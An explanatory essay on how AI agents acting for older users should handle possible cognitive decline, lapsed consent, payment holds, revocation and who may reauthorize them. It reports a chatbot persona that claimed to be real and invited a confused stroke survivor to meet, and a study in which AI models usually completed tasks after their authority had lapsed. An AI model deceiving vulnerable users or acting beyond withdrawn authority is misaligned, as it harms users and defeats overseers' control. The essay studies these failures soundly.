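Breithaupt and colleagues gave their system an easier and more practical task. It interviews people who are already due to see a specialist, usually with a relative in the room, and gives the doctor a transcript. The team first wrote mostly yes-or-no questions, but the first five participants answered so briefly that the team switched to open questions with follow-ups. The system waits up to ten seconds before speaking because its users often need time to remember. The team tested it with 30 adults with suspected dementia.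 Among those whom specialists also interviewed separately, the symptoms it drew out agreed fairly well with those the specialists found. The researchers did not test whether it could diagnose anyone. For Ruth's agent, this work is more useful for deciding how to ask questions once something seems wrong than for spotting a problem in ordinary messages.

### When the software mishears

If Ruth talks to her agent, every sign in her conversation first passes through speech recognition, which turns her voice into text. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Whisper, a widely used speech recognition model, on recordings of 83 older adults reading commands to Amazon's Alexa. The software made about 14 more errors per 100 words for people with dementia than for people with normal cognition. It did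 no worse for people with mild cognitive impairment, and the larger version of Whisper narrowed the gap for those with dementia. Quieter speech, a rougher voice and the pattern of pauses helped predict the errors.

The gap was widest for household commands such as turning on a light. Suppose Ruth asks for the bedroom light three times because the software misheard her twice. If the log keeps only the text, or only the number of attempts, the agent could mistake this for repetitive questioning and treat the software's failure as evidence of her decline. The agent should therefore not count repeats that follow its own errors as signs of decline.

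Some researchers have deliberately used speech recognition errors to help detect dementia. Cohn and colleagues cite a study in which dementia detectors worked better with error-filled transcripts than with perfect ones. That may help in a laboratory where everyone reads the same sentences, but it would be risky in a consumer product. Speech recognition also makes more errors for people with less common accents, so they would get more false alarms.

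### A sign, an impairment and an incapacity

Paying a bill twice is a sign that something may have changed for Ruth. A doctor has to diagnose an impairment such as dementia. Only incapacity for a particular decision, such as whether to let software move her savings, bears directly on her consent, and none of the systems above detects it. Trendl and colleagues came closest to detecting it, but an attorney's report that someone has lost financial capacity covers all their money and does not show which decisions they can still make.

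Grief, depression or a new phone could make Ruth's messages and payments look different even if she has no impairment. Impairment without incapacity is also common, as the Hong Kong research on financial decisions showed. *The WALLET Study*, which combined bank statements with interviews of older people in the early stages of memory loss, likewise found no support for declaring that people with memory loss lack financial capacity. Its method is a good model for an agent, because the researchers first looked for patterns in the statements and then asked the person to explain them.

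Incapacity can also come without warning in the data. The financial studies measured changes over months and years, but Ruth's delirium developed within days, and she might have sent no messages while she was on the ward.

### How many alarms would be right

When most users are well, many of the alarms from even a fairly accurate detector are false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of an agent's 1,000 users have a cognitive impairment. The detector flags 80% of people with an impairment (its sensitivity) and doesn't flag 90% of people without one (its specificity). It would flag 40 of the 50 impaired users and 95 of the 950 others, so only 40 of its 135 alarms, about 30%, would be right.

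Checking the flagged people a second time can improve this considerably. The table assumes that the second check is as accurate as the first and that the company acts only if both checks flag the person.

| Scenario, per 1,000 users | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Impaired users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 5% impaired | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 |
| Two independent checks, 5% impaired | 32 | 10 | 77% | 18 |
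| Two checks that share half their false alarms, 5% impaired | 32 | 48 | 40% | 18 |
| One check, 11% impaired | 88 | 89 | 50% | 22 |

Most of the benefit depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If Ruth is partly deaf and the first check analyses her spoken answers, a second check of her spoken answers will probably go wrong for the same reason. Talking to Maureen, or checking whether Ruth has really paid the gas bill twice, would be much more independent. However, adding a second check raises the number of impaired users the system misses from ten to 18.

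The last row uses the share of Americans aged 65 and over who have dementia, which Gresenz and colleagues put at more than 11%. Alarms are more often right among older users only because more of these users are impaired, so the same detector would be nearly useless among users in their thirties.

Real detectors may not be this good. A detector with the rates that Gautam and colleagues' best set-up achieved on 31 people would produce about 36 correct alarms and 238 false ones, so only 13% of its alarms would be correct. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If a detector with 90% specificity checked users every month, and its errors were unrelated each time, about 72% of healthy users would get at least one false alarm within a year.

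Even a correct alarm in this example means only that the user has an impairment. If all 40 had mild cognitive impairment and resembled the Hong Kong group, about two of them would be unable to make everyday financial decisions. If they all had mild Alzheimer's disease, about 19 would. So between about two and 19 of the 135 alarms would concern someone who lacked that capacity. The true number could be higher, because a detector probably catches severe impairment more easily than mild impairment, but an alarm alone would still be far from enough to establish whether a user can consent.

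An alarm with a 30% chance of being right is still useful, because that is plenty to justify a gentle question, though far too little to justify freezing someone's account.

### A chatbot that ignored plain warnings

In one well-documented case, a user's vulnerability was apparent without a statistical detector. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, describes Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey. He had suffered a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away.

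He began messaging "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta created, on Facebook Messenger. In a conversation of about a thousand words, with much of his side garbled, he told the chatbot that he had had a stroke and was confused. He repeatedly asked whether it was real. The chatbot assured him that it was, flirted with him and gave him an address in New York. A notice that AI generated the messages appeared at the top of the chat, but the first few messages pushed it off the screen.

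On the evening of 25 March 2025 he set off for the train with a suitcase, fell near a car park in New Brunswick and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March, after three days on life support. Meta declined to comment on his death.

The companion chatbot Big sis Billie carried on after a user had said plainly that he was confused. It had no authority over his money or bookings, so his case does not involve a lapsed grant of authority. A modest check could have led the chatbot to drop the invitation, and little would have been lost if he had turned out to be well. We can't know whether that would have saved him, since his wife, his daughter and the police all failed to keep him at home. A rule against claiming to be a real person would also have helped, without any need to detect his confusion.

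Meta told Reuters that it had removed guidelines permitting romantic conversations with children. When the article appeared in August 2025, Meta had not changed the guidelines that allowed false information and romantic role-play with adults. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter found that the persona was still proposing meetings in person. The persona's Instagram account later went offline, according to The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm*. Reuters won a Pulitzer Prize in May 2026 for its reporting on Meta (Ax, 2026, *Reuters wins beat reporting Pulitzer for Meta investigations*).

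In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari, a legal scholar at Stanford, worried that lawmakers would concentrate on age checks for children and overlook vulnerable adults. Meta could not have learned from an age check that Wongbandue was confused, since most 76-year-olds are not.

### Consent to being monitored

Ruth's agreement to let software pay her rent doesn't mean she agreed to let it assess her mind, though a company could take his death as a reason to monitor every user for decline. In the European Union, an inference that she may be developing dementia would probably count as health data, even if it came entirely from her bills. A US government-funded project listed on Grantome, a database of research grants, set out to study whether financial data reveal so much about health that they need extra privacy protection.

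The existing studies obtained consent in very different ways. Trendl and colleagues studied bank customers who had accepted a privacy notice allowing research on their anonymised data. That is reasonable for research that never reports back on anyone, but it would be a poor basis for telling a customer's son that his mother may have dementia. In *Aging and Financial Capacity*, Wild, Marcoe and colleagues (2020) enrolled 73 older adults in a year-long programme that monitored their accounts and generated alerts about unusual transactions. These participants had agreed to the monitoring itself, which is much closer to what an AI agent would need.

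Some help requires no assessment of the user. If Ruth is about to pay the gas bill twice, the agent can point out that she paid it on Tuesday, as it would for a 30-year-old user. It needs separate permission to combine such events to judge whether she is declining. A user who refuses that permission should still get the ordinary warnings.

The best time to ask Ruth about monitoring is while she clearly has capacity, because she may not be able to agree later, when monitoring would be most useful. Some people would rather not know, and they should be able to say no. They may feel differently later, as the storyboard study by Chang and colleagues suggests, so Ruth should be asked again at her yearly review and have an easy way to turn the monitoring off. If she turns it off while she is confused, the agent faces the same difficulty as with any other instruction she gives in that state, so she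 should decide in advance what should happen.

Ruth should normally see any result first. But people with dementia may not recognise the problem or may forget the message, so she should also name someone else to receive it. Relatives often supervise a person's online banking already. But a dishonest son could exploit a warning that Ruth is losing track of her money, so Maureen is a safer choice than Daniel alone.

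Ruth's insurer, her landlord and the marketing team at the company that runs the agent should see none of this data. The company will inevitably hold some of it, but could process most of it on her device and delete old false alarms. Otherwise a false alarm from when she was 76 could still be on file when she is 82, and somebody could use it to argue that she had lacked capacity all along.

Maureen also needs to know what the agent has observed. If it tells her that Ruth has paid the gas bill twice and asked about the rent six times since breakfast, she can ring up and ask what is going on. She can't do much with a 30% chance of cognitive impairment, and hearing that number may lead her to start treating her friend as a patient.

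## When an AI agent should treat consent as lapsed

Suppose Ruth is 80, and Maureen has left her a message and is waiting for a call back. Ruth's agent is due to pay her rent on Friday and is about to move £3,000 of her savings into an account she has never used. Nobody will assess her capacity before Friday. The agent needs a way to decide which tasks to continue in the meantime, because stopping everything would leave her rent unpaid.

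### Lapse and withdrawal

Ruth withdraws consent when she tells the agent to stop sending Daniel her test results. The company can record what she said and when. If she has capacity, the agent should obey at once, however useful the sharing was. Consent to a kind of action lapses when the agent should stop relying on it even though nobody has withdrawn it. A lapse comes with no instruction, so someone has to infer it from other facts and may get it wrong.

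Computer systems usually let permission be withdrawn or expire. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a digital credential that gives an agent permission from a start date to an end date, when it expires automatically. The owner can revoke it sooner if, for example, the agent misbehaves. If Ruth loses capacity in the fourth month of a one-year permission, she is unlikely to think of revoking it, so it will probably run for another eight months.

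A hold is a pause in using a grant while someone checks whether it is still valid. If Ruth was only tired, the hold ends and the grant continues. After a lapse, the agent needs a new grant. A company that treated every doubt as a lapse would make Ruth set up her agent again after each bad day.

### Testing six possible triggers

The easiest trigger to enforce is a date. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a user sign a standing grant with limits, a schedule and a fixed end date, and that software use it to issue a short-lived permission for each run. Ruth's standing grant might last a year, while the permission to pay September's rent lasts an hour. Short-lived permissions would limit what a thief could do with a stolen one, but they would not help if Ruth lost capacity, because the standing grant would go on producing new ones until it expired.

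If she is equally likely to lose capacity on any day of the year, consent that expires yearly will outlast her capacity by an average of six months. Monthly renewal cuts this to about two weeks, but with four jobs she would have 48 renewals a year and would soon approve them without reading. An expiry date is still a useful backstop, as long as silence doesn't count as renewal.

Some permissions should end with the task they were given for. In an example from *Lingering Authority* (2026), a coding agent gets access to one extra file for part of a job and loses it when that part is finished. An agent that opens Ruth's hospital letter to book a follow-up appointment should likewise lose access to the letter once it has made the booking. Nobody has to judge her mental state to apply this rule. But the task of paying her rent lasts until she moves out, and the agent may keep paying after that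 unless someone tells it the tenancy is over.

Software updates can undermine a grant just as they can undermine Ruth's directive. But ending the grant at every update would be unworkable, because Ruth would have to keep judging technical changes that few people could evaluate. An update should end the grant only if it affects what the agent can do with her money or data.

Ruth's own circumstances can also change, such as when a friend dies, she moves house, or she appoints an attorney. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes conditional grants, such as one that lets an agent read an employee's mailbox only inside the company's network. Ruth could similarly let Daniel see her appointments only while he is her emergency contact. This works for conditions that she anticipated and software can check. Other changes should usually prompt a review and leave the grant in force, because Ruth still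 has to pay her rent after a friend dies. A financial adviser similarly told Greenberg (2026), in *Cognitive decline planning can’t wait for the holiday table*, that the person a client named in a power of attorney years ago may no longer be the best choice.

If Ruth objects to a task and has capacity, she has withdrawn her consent. If her capacity is in doubt, the agent should normally still pause the task, because a short pause does little harm for most tasks and her objection may be sound. In her directive, she made exceptions for the rent and the tablets. Pausing does not settle the harder question of whether a confused objection should permanently override her earlier instructions.

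Evidence of lost capacity is the only trigger that directly concerns whether the user's consent is valid. It is also the hardest to apply, because the agent's evidence is usually weak. Once there is a court order, the legal rules on termination apply. Until then, the company needs a rule for how the agent should act when the user's capacity is uncertain.

### How research on agent authorization handles time

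Security researchers have been working on a related problem that arises even when the user's mental capacity has not changed. An agent may get approval at ten o'clock and act at eleven, by which time someone may have withdrawn the approval or the facts may have changed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, calls this "authorization decay". An access token that has not expired does not show that the authority behind it still holds.

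The obvious remedy is to check again just before acting. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this before every privileged action, especially after a delay, a retry or a change of context. The check may fail if it is left to the agent. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested five AI models on tasks in which the authority for an action could disappear before the model acted. The instructions stated the authorization rule. When nothing signalled the change, all five usually finished the task anyway, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all the unauthorized actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, and fewer of those by Qwen and Gemma.

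Santos-Grueiro therefore has the service that carries out the action, such as the bank, check for current authority and refuse any action without it. This should work well when Ruth has told someone she withdraws her consent. It helps much less when she has lost capacity, because there may be no notice to send and no record for the bank to look up.

The same paper identifies a subtler error, in which a system combines genuine pieces of evidence that don't belong together. Suppose Ruth's doctor writes that she can make decisions about her medicines, and Ruth says yes to the £3,000 transfer. Both records are genuine and recent, so a system that checked separately for a capacity letter and a yes would allow the transfer, even though the letter concerns a different decision. Santos-Grueiro's solution requires one complete justification in which every part refers to the same approval. A capacity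 record would likewise have to concern the decision being approved.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, tie a grant to the agent's current state. The grant specifies at the outset which changes to the agent it can survive and sets a limit on what the agent may ever do under it. If the agent changes in a way that isn't listed, the system suspends the grant, even if the next action is harmless. If the change is listed, the agent's active powers can shrink freely, but they can grow only on specified evidence and never past the limit. Zhang and Zhang also point out that the risk can rise when the software stays the same, as when a coding agent moves from testing a program to publishing it, which has much larger consequences. For Ruth, the equivalent is an agent that moves from comparing savings accounts to opening one.

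*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a system that recalculates an agent's authority whenever the evidence behind it changes. Its example is a trading agent tested in calm markets. If the market becomes chaotic, those tests no longer support letting the agent trade alone, so its limits shrink even though nobody has changed the agent or the policy. The system numbers each version of the agent's authority. If an order approved under version 41 is still in a queue when new evidence reduces the agent's limits and creates version 42, the system rejects the order and the agent has to seek approval again. Authority can also expand when the evidence improves, which would suit a user who recovers from delirium.

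The Anumati protocol (Kadaboina, 2026) covers agents that accept another service's terms on a user's behalf. It requires new consent when the service changes its policy, when the agent's model, tools or settings change, or when the identity of the human behind the agent changes. Ruth's dementia would not trigger any of these conditions, because at 82 she has the same name, account and identity number as she had at 74.

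Kadaboina also gives a reason not to rely on renewal alone. At a company where he had built a careful system for recording which version of the terms each user accepted, the median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen, so a record of acceptance did not show that the user had understood the terms.

### A place for the user's capacity

Medda and Gong (2026), in *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, come closest to making authority depend on capacity. The software they designed to coordinate care at home keeps separate records of a person's capacity for a given decision, her wishes, and the permission for each action. Fixed rules check the current records before an action goes ahead. A person with the right authority, not the software, has to assess capacity.

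| Design | What can reduce or end the agent's authority | Closest thing to a check on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Santos-Grueiro | A withdrawn approval, or a change in the facts it depended on | Whether her approval is still live |
| Zhang and Zhang | A change in the agent or its task that the grant doesn't allow for | Whether she has issued a new grant |
| Shajari | New evidence about the agent or its surroundings, or a changed policy | The limits and tolerance for risk she has set |
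| Kadaboina | A new policy, a changed agent or a different human | Whether she is the same person |
| Medda and Gong | Missing or outdated consent, approval or care records | A record of her capacity for the decision |

Medda and Gong tested their design on 18 simulated scenarios, and it handled all of them correctly. In one, a person had withdrawn permission to contact a relative, and the software refused to contact them. When the researchers removed the part of its memory that held current consent, it contacted the relative. But they wrote the scenarios from the same requirements as the design. None of the 18 involves a change in the capacity record, so nobody has tested how the most relevant system so far responds to one.

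The other designs could probably be extended. Santos-Grueiro's system already checks the facts on which an approval depends, and "Ruth can make this decision" could be one of them. But each fact needs a trusted source, and the agent should not be its only source. Zhang and Zhang warn that an agent that supplies the evidence for its own promotion partly controls its own powers. If Ruth's agent could renew its authority by asking her an easy question and recording that she had passed, a company that earns money from the agent would have an incentive to keep the question easy.

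Capacity is also harder to look up than a market price or a software version. A doctor's letter from March may be wrong by May, and most users will have no letter. A check at the moment of action can ensure that the agent uses the latest evidence, but that evidence will often leave real doubt.

### A rule for continuing or suspending

Let p be the probability that Ruth lacks the capacity for one particular decision. Let S be the cost of wrongly suspending the action when she has capacity, and C the cost of wrongly continuing when she doesn't. If the agent suspends the action, the expected cost is (1 − p) × S, and if it continues, the expected cost is p × C. Suspending is cheaper when p × C is greater than (1 − p) × S, which rearranges to:

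**p > S / (S + C)**

The costs below are invented, and p is 0.3 throughout.

| Action | S | C | Suspend if p is above | Expected cost of suspending | Expected cost of continuing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the usual rent | 100 | 5 | 0.95 | 70 | 1.5 | Continue |
| Send Daniel a test result | 10 | 40 | 0.20 | 7 | 12 | Hold |
| Make a new savings transfer | 5 | 100 | 0.05 | 3.5 | 30 | Hold |

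The same doubt about Ruth therefore leads to different answers for different jobs. She could lose the flat if the rent isn't paid, while paying it after her consent has lapsed does little harm because she owes the money. Delaying a transfer from her savings by a few days would cost her a little interest, but a bad transfer could cost her thousands of pounds.

Nobody can measure C and S exactly, but the decisions about the rent and the savings transfer don't need much precision. The agent should suspend the rent only if its C were more than 40 times larger, and make the savings transfer only if its S were more than eight times larger. The test result is a closer call, because the agent should send it if C were 20 instead of 40.

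In the formula, p is the probability that the user lacks capacity, not that the user is impaired. For the detector whose alarms were right about impairment 30% of the time, p for everyday financial decisions would be only about 1.5% to 14%. At 14% the agent should still hold the savings transfer, but at 1.5% it should let it through. A company that used 30% as p would delay transfers by many people who can manage their own money.

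### What the rule leaves out

The formula omits H, the harm that suspending an action does to someone who lacks capacity. Without H, the agent would stop paying Ruth's rent once it was 96% sure that she lacked capacity, even though her landlord can evict her whether or not she has capacity. With H included, the threshold becomes S / (S + C − H), as long as C is greater than H. If H is at least as large as C, the agent should never suspend the action on these grounds. H is 90 for the rent, so the agent should keep paying however sure it is that Ruth lacks capacity, and help find someone with authority to take over. For the savings transfer, H is close to zero, so the threshold hardly changes.

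A longer hold can also do more harm. If Ruth is capable, a two-day hold on the savings transfer might do her a harm of 5, but a two-month hold could do her a harm of 50 if she needs the money for a new boiler. That raises the threshold from about 0.05 to 0.33. At p = 0.3, the agent should hold the transfer for two days but not for two months unless it learns something new. The main reason for a hold is the chance to find out more, so it should end if nobody is trying to.

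The rule doesn't determine legal authority. A small, sensible payment can still be unauthorized, and once a company has a court order finding that Ruth can't manage her finances, showing that C is small doesn't give it new authority. The agent also shouldn't make a transfer that Ruth never allowed, however certain it is that she has capacity.

It also doesn't fully account for the wrong of overriding a capable person, because S can include Ruth's lost interest and her annoyance but not easily her loss of control over her own life. A better approach is to limit what the agent may do on weak evidence. Since the law presumes capacity, a 5% chance of incapacity could justify a question and a night's delay, but never a decision to hand control to Daniel.

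It also matters who picks the numbers. Ruth may sue the company if a transfer goes wrong, but nearly all the harm from an unnecessary hold falls on her. A company that picked the numbers itself would therefore tend to exaggerate C and hold too many transfers, unless it earned a fee on each transfer, in which case it might do the opposite. Ruth could set the rough priorities herself in her directive while she is well.

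### A graded response

The formula compares only two options, but the agent has several cheaper ones. For the £3,000 transfer they might run as follows.

| Step | What the agent does | When it goes further |
|---|---|---|
| Explain again | Tells Ruth in two short sentences what will happen, then asks where the money will be afterwards | Her answer doesn't fit the explanation, or she doesn't reply |
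| Confirm at another time of day | Asks again the next morning, when she is usually at her clearest | Her two answers disagree, or she still can't follow the explanation |
| Hold | Tells her that the transfer is waiting, for 14 days at most, and carries on with everything else | A few days pass and the doubt remains |
| Notify | Tells Maureen what has happened | Maureen is worried too, or other jobs show the same problem |
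| Narrow to essentials | Continues only the rent and the tablets while someone arranges an assessment | The assessment finds that she can't make these decisions |
| Stop | Ends the old grant for those decisions and refers them to someone with authority | |

The agent delays the transfer while it asks its questions, but it begins a formal hold only if they don't settle the matter. Most cases should end at one of the first two steps. If Ruth was tired on Tuesday evening and explains the transfer perfectly on Wednesday morning, the transfer is delayed by only one night.

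*Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026), a study of generative AI for older adults with cognitive impairment, separates features that help people think from features that protect them by restricting the AI or involving another person. It describes systems that help by breaking a complex task into smaller steps and asking guiding questions, as the early steps in the table do. From the fourth step on, other people gain influence over Ruth's affairs, so the agent needs better evidence before taking those steps. The study found that involving another person could let an activity continue safely, but this also shifts some authority to that person.

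The agent should be able to skip steps. If someone seems to be emptying Ruth's account, it should hold the payment before explaining anything, and if a court order arrives, it has no reason to question her first. The agent should also be able to reverse steps. When Ruth recovers from an infection, the jobs it narrowed should return to their full scope without a new sign-up, because her original consent never lapsed.

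Relatives' powers need limits as well. In Medda and Gong's design, a carer can raise a concern, which opens a task for someone to review, but can't change any permissions by doing so. The software also can't alter medication on its own authority, and it needs a named person's approval before it shares a summary of someone's care. Under similar rules, Daniel could prompt the agent to check on his mother, or to hold an unusual payment if she had agreed to that in her directive, but he couldn't narrow the permissions she had granted just by reporting that she seemed muddled.

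Ruth and Maureen should be able to see afterwards what the agent held and why. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* cared about whether an agent's action was allowed, and also about whether they could undo it and work out what had happened. A hold is easy to undo, but only if Ruth knows about it.

### Holds and trusted contacts at US brokerages

American brokerage firms already use a version of this response. FINRA, their regulator, lets a firm pause a customer's transaction or withdrawal if it reasonably believes someone is exploiting the customer financially. The rule covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults whom the firm reasonably believes to have an impairment.

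Under FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*, the firm must immediately begin an internal review. It must also notify the customer's trusted contact and everyone authorized to transact on the account. *FINRA’s Expansion of Safeguards to Prevent the Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*, a law firm's summary, gives the deadline for these notices as two business days. The firm need not notify a trusted contact it suspects of the exploitation. Ruth's agent would need the same exception, because the person it was about to notify might be the one taking her money.

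The hold expires unless the firm has grounds to extend it. FINRA began allowing extensions to 55 business days in March 2022, and in August 2026 it proposed a much longer limit (FINRA, 2026). InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* sets out the conditions.

| Stage | Maximum total hold | Condition for reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial hold | 15 business days (3 weeks) | A reasonable belief that exploitation is happening or will happen |
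| First extension | 25 business days (5 weeks) | The internal review supports that belief |
| Second extension | 55 business days (11 weeks) | The firm has reported the matter to a state regulator or agency, or to a court |
| Proposed further extensions | 145 business days (29 weeks) | The authority has not responded, the firm keeps following up, and it still believes there is exploitation |

The proposal would also create Rule 2166, which would allow a delay of up to 10 business days for a customer of any age when the firm reasonably suspects fraud. According to Greenberg, the SEC had not acted on the filing as of the autumn 2026 comment period, so the limit remains 55 business days.

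A trusted contact is someone the firm can call if it can't reach the customer or is worried about her health or possible exploitation. Rule 4512 covers how firms collect this information. The contact can't make decisions or trade on the account, so the role is a good model for Maureen, who could learn about a problem without gaining control of Ruth's money. However, Greenberg reports that only 42% of investors say they have named a trusted contact, and that 81% of the others don't recall being asked to. The August proposal would let firms call this person an "emergency contact", which more people might understand. An AI company could get more users to name a contact by asking everyone at sign-up.

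The brokerage rule, FINRA Rule 2165, doesn't fully fit AI agents, because it allows a hold only when the firm suspects exploitation. If Ruth makes a confused transfer between her own accounts and nobody is cheating her, the rule gives no basis for a hold. It also applies only to FINRA's member firms, so an AI company would need its own authority to hold a payment. The simplest source of that authority would be Ruth's directive.

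Long holds can harm the customer. *Edward Jones backs senior protection rules after $3 million account freeze* (Cohen, 2026) reports on an 86-year-old man in Dallas who tried to withdraw money and found that his brokerage, Edward Jones, had temporarily locked his account. He eventually moved to Merrill Lynch. Being able to change brokers gives a customer some remedy against an overcautious firm, but Ruth might find it much harder to leave if her agent's company held her payment settings, her directive and years of notes about her.

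Other critics think the rule is too weak. PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, complained that it allows firms to place holds but doesn't require them to. The same choice arises for AI agents. A company with complete discretion might ignore obvious exploitation, while one with a strict duty to place holds might freeze the payments of any old person who behaved unusually. A reasonable compromise would require the company to ask questions and notify the contact, but let it decide whether to place a hold and limit how long the hold can last. On the formula above, the 15-day initial limit looks about right for Ruth's savings transfer and 145 days would need very strong evidence, but either would be too long to delay her rent.

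### Why a stop may not take effect at once

Suppose an assessment finds that Ruth can no longer manage her savings. On Tuesday Daniel, acting under a power of attorney, tells the agent to stop all savings transfers, and the agent confirms that it has. But on Monday it had queued one transfer for Wednesday and given another company's software a separate credential to open a savings account. The bank had also accepted a third instruction and was still processing it. All three could go through after the agent has shut down.

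Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, a paper from September 2026, explain why the usual signs of a successful stop are unreliable:

- A confirmed cancellation shows that another system received the request and perhaps tried to act on it. Work already under way may continue.
- When a program closes, only that program has ended. Jobs it sent elsewhere can still run.
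- Once the issuer revokes a token, nobody should accept that token again. Other credentials created from it may still work, and so may operations that no longer need to check it.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a related failure, in which someone shuts down a supervising agent and the agents it started keep running with nobody in charge. A stop signal therefore has to reach every agent that received part of the job. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, argue that revocation should invalidate an agent's credentials and stop pending actions.

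Zhu and Wang's protocol first ends the old grant in a central record, so nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each outside service, such as the bank, then puts up what they call a fence, which makes it refuse any further action that depends on the old grant. The services also account for messages that were in transit between them. Without that step, the bank and the savings company could each report an empty queue while an instruction was travelling from one to the other.

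In the simulated tests, which involved no real banks, a previously scheduled action still went through in two runs that relied on cancellation alone and in one that ended the grant centrally without a fence. The action failed in both runs that used the central record and the fence together. It also failed when the researchers restarted the system and when an outdated process tried to carry it out. The tests support the point that the service carrying out the payment has to refuse it, but they don't show how many services would be willing to build fences.

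The protocol also covers work that has more than one source of authority. If Daniel has separately authorized the rent, cancelling everything connected with Ruth's old grant would stop a valid payment. Leaving the payment alone would also be wrong, because it might still rely on the grant that has just ended. Zhu and Wang therefore switch the payment explicitly to Daniel's authority before the old grant disappears.

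Stopping an agent does not reverse instructions that a service has already accepted. If the bank accepted a transfer before it began blocking the agent's instructions, the money may still move, and someone will have to ask for it back. An agent can reduce this risk by sending each savings transfer to the bank on the day it is due, rather than scheduling a year of transfers in advance.

The protocol gives one of three results: the old grant can no longer cause new actions at the services it covers, something is still active, or the status is unknown. The status is unknown when a service doesn't respond or has no way to report it, and the system never treats a timeout as success. Ruth's agent should give Daniel the same detail. It might tell him that it will start no new transfers and that the bank has cancelled Wednesday's, but that the company opening the savings account hasn't replied, so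 he knows which company to call.

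## Who may reauthorize the agent

Once Ruth's grant over her savings ends, the agent can't move that money until someone gives it a new one. Ruth is the best person to do so. If she can't, the agent has to look for someone else, and several of the people who might offer have no right to decide. The table gives a sensible order in which to look. It draws on the law about human surrogates because no order has been established for AI agents.

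| Who | What they may approve | What the agent should check | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, when she has capacity | Any job she understands now | Whether she can say what the job does | Shorter grants if her clear spells are short |
| Ruth, with a supporter | Any job she understands with help | Her own answer, after the help | The supporter can't answer for her |
| An attorney she appointed | Jobs within the power she signed | The registered document, and whether it is in force | No gifts or payments to himself without express authority |
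| A guardian or deputy | Whatever the court order covers | The order, its scope and its end date | Nothing outside the order |
| A default surrogate under statute | One health decision at a time | The relationship, and whether anyone ranks higher | No power over money |
| A relative with her password | Nothing | Who is really typing | May help Ruth prepare a decision |
| The company | Nothing new | Its own reasons for acting | May pause or narrow a job, and undo its own pause |
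| The AI agent | Nothing | Whether someone above has approved | May explain, remind and report |

A court can restrict or remove an attorney, so a court order takes priority when it conflicts with a power of attorney. The guardian is still lower in the table because the agent should look for someone Ruth chose before anyone asks a court to choose for her.

### Ruth, alone or with a supporter

The law presumes that Ruth has capacity, so on a day when she understands a job, she can renew the agent's authority to do it without anyone's permission, whatever her diagnosis. If she is clear only on some mornings, she should keep to single purchases and short renewals, since she couldn't supervise the agent through a longer one. She could also use a clear morning to choose someone to decide for her later.

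The British Columbia Law Institute's *Dementia + Decision-Making* (2024), a guide for family carers, describes supported decision-making, in which the person still decides but has help. It suggests asking health care staff to speak directly to the person, and taking written information away to discuss instead of deciding on the spot. An agent could likewise ask Ruth directly, even if Daniel usually answers her messages, and give her a page to go through with Maureen. Maureen may explain the page, but Ruth has to make the decision.

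Software can provide support too. Bennett, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *Assistive technologies for people with dementia*, ask whether technology that helps with memory, or splits a complicated choice into manageable ones, could let people make their own health decisions for longer. Ruth's agent could help her this way with most decisions, but not with whether to keep the agent, because the company has an interest in her answer.

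### The dispute over Article 12

Some disability rights advocates would keep only the first two rows of the table. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people equal recognition before the law. The committee that monitors the convention takes this to mean that poor mental capacity never justifies denying someone legal capacity, the standing to hold rights and make decisions that the law recognises. The committee's *General comment No. 1* (2014) tells governments to replace substitute decision-making with support that respects a person's "will and preferences". It says that support "should never amount to substitute decision-making" (quoted in *Best interests, benefit, will and preference*). The committee has kept to this position. In 2025 it criticised Finland for the large number of disabled people under guardianship, according to a compilation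 by the International Disability Alliance (2025).

This position is attractive in dementia, where any line between capacity and incapacity has to be drawn through a gradual change. *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons* instead describes support that grows with the person's needs, from explaining things in simpler terms to reconstructing her will and preferences.

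Critics reply that some people can't form or express a decision, however much help they get. When Ruth is delirious and can't follow a sentence, no explanation will enable her to decide on a £2,000 payment. If Daniel works out what she would want and approves the payment, he has made the decision. Calling this support could obscure his responsibility for it. *Psychiatric Advance Directives Under the Convention on the Rights of Persons* lists the Human Rights Committee and the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture among the UN bodies that disagree with the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act*, which draws on the latter committee's position, regrets that the committee never precisely defines "will and preferences" or the "best interests" approach it wants to abolish.

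A power of attorney that Ruth signs herself is a borderline case of substitute decision-making. Under the corrected text of *General comment No. 1* (2014), from the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, an arrangement is substitute decision-making if it meets any one of three conditions: it removes a person's legal capacity, even for one decision; someone else can appoint the substitute against the person's will; or the substitute decides by the person's supposed objective best interests. Ruth chose Daniel, and his power need not stop her from acting for herself, so the objection would mostly depend on how he decides. The UN High Commissioner has said that governments should promote powers of attorney.

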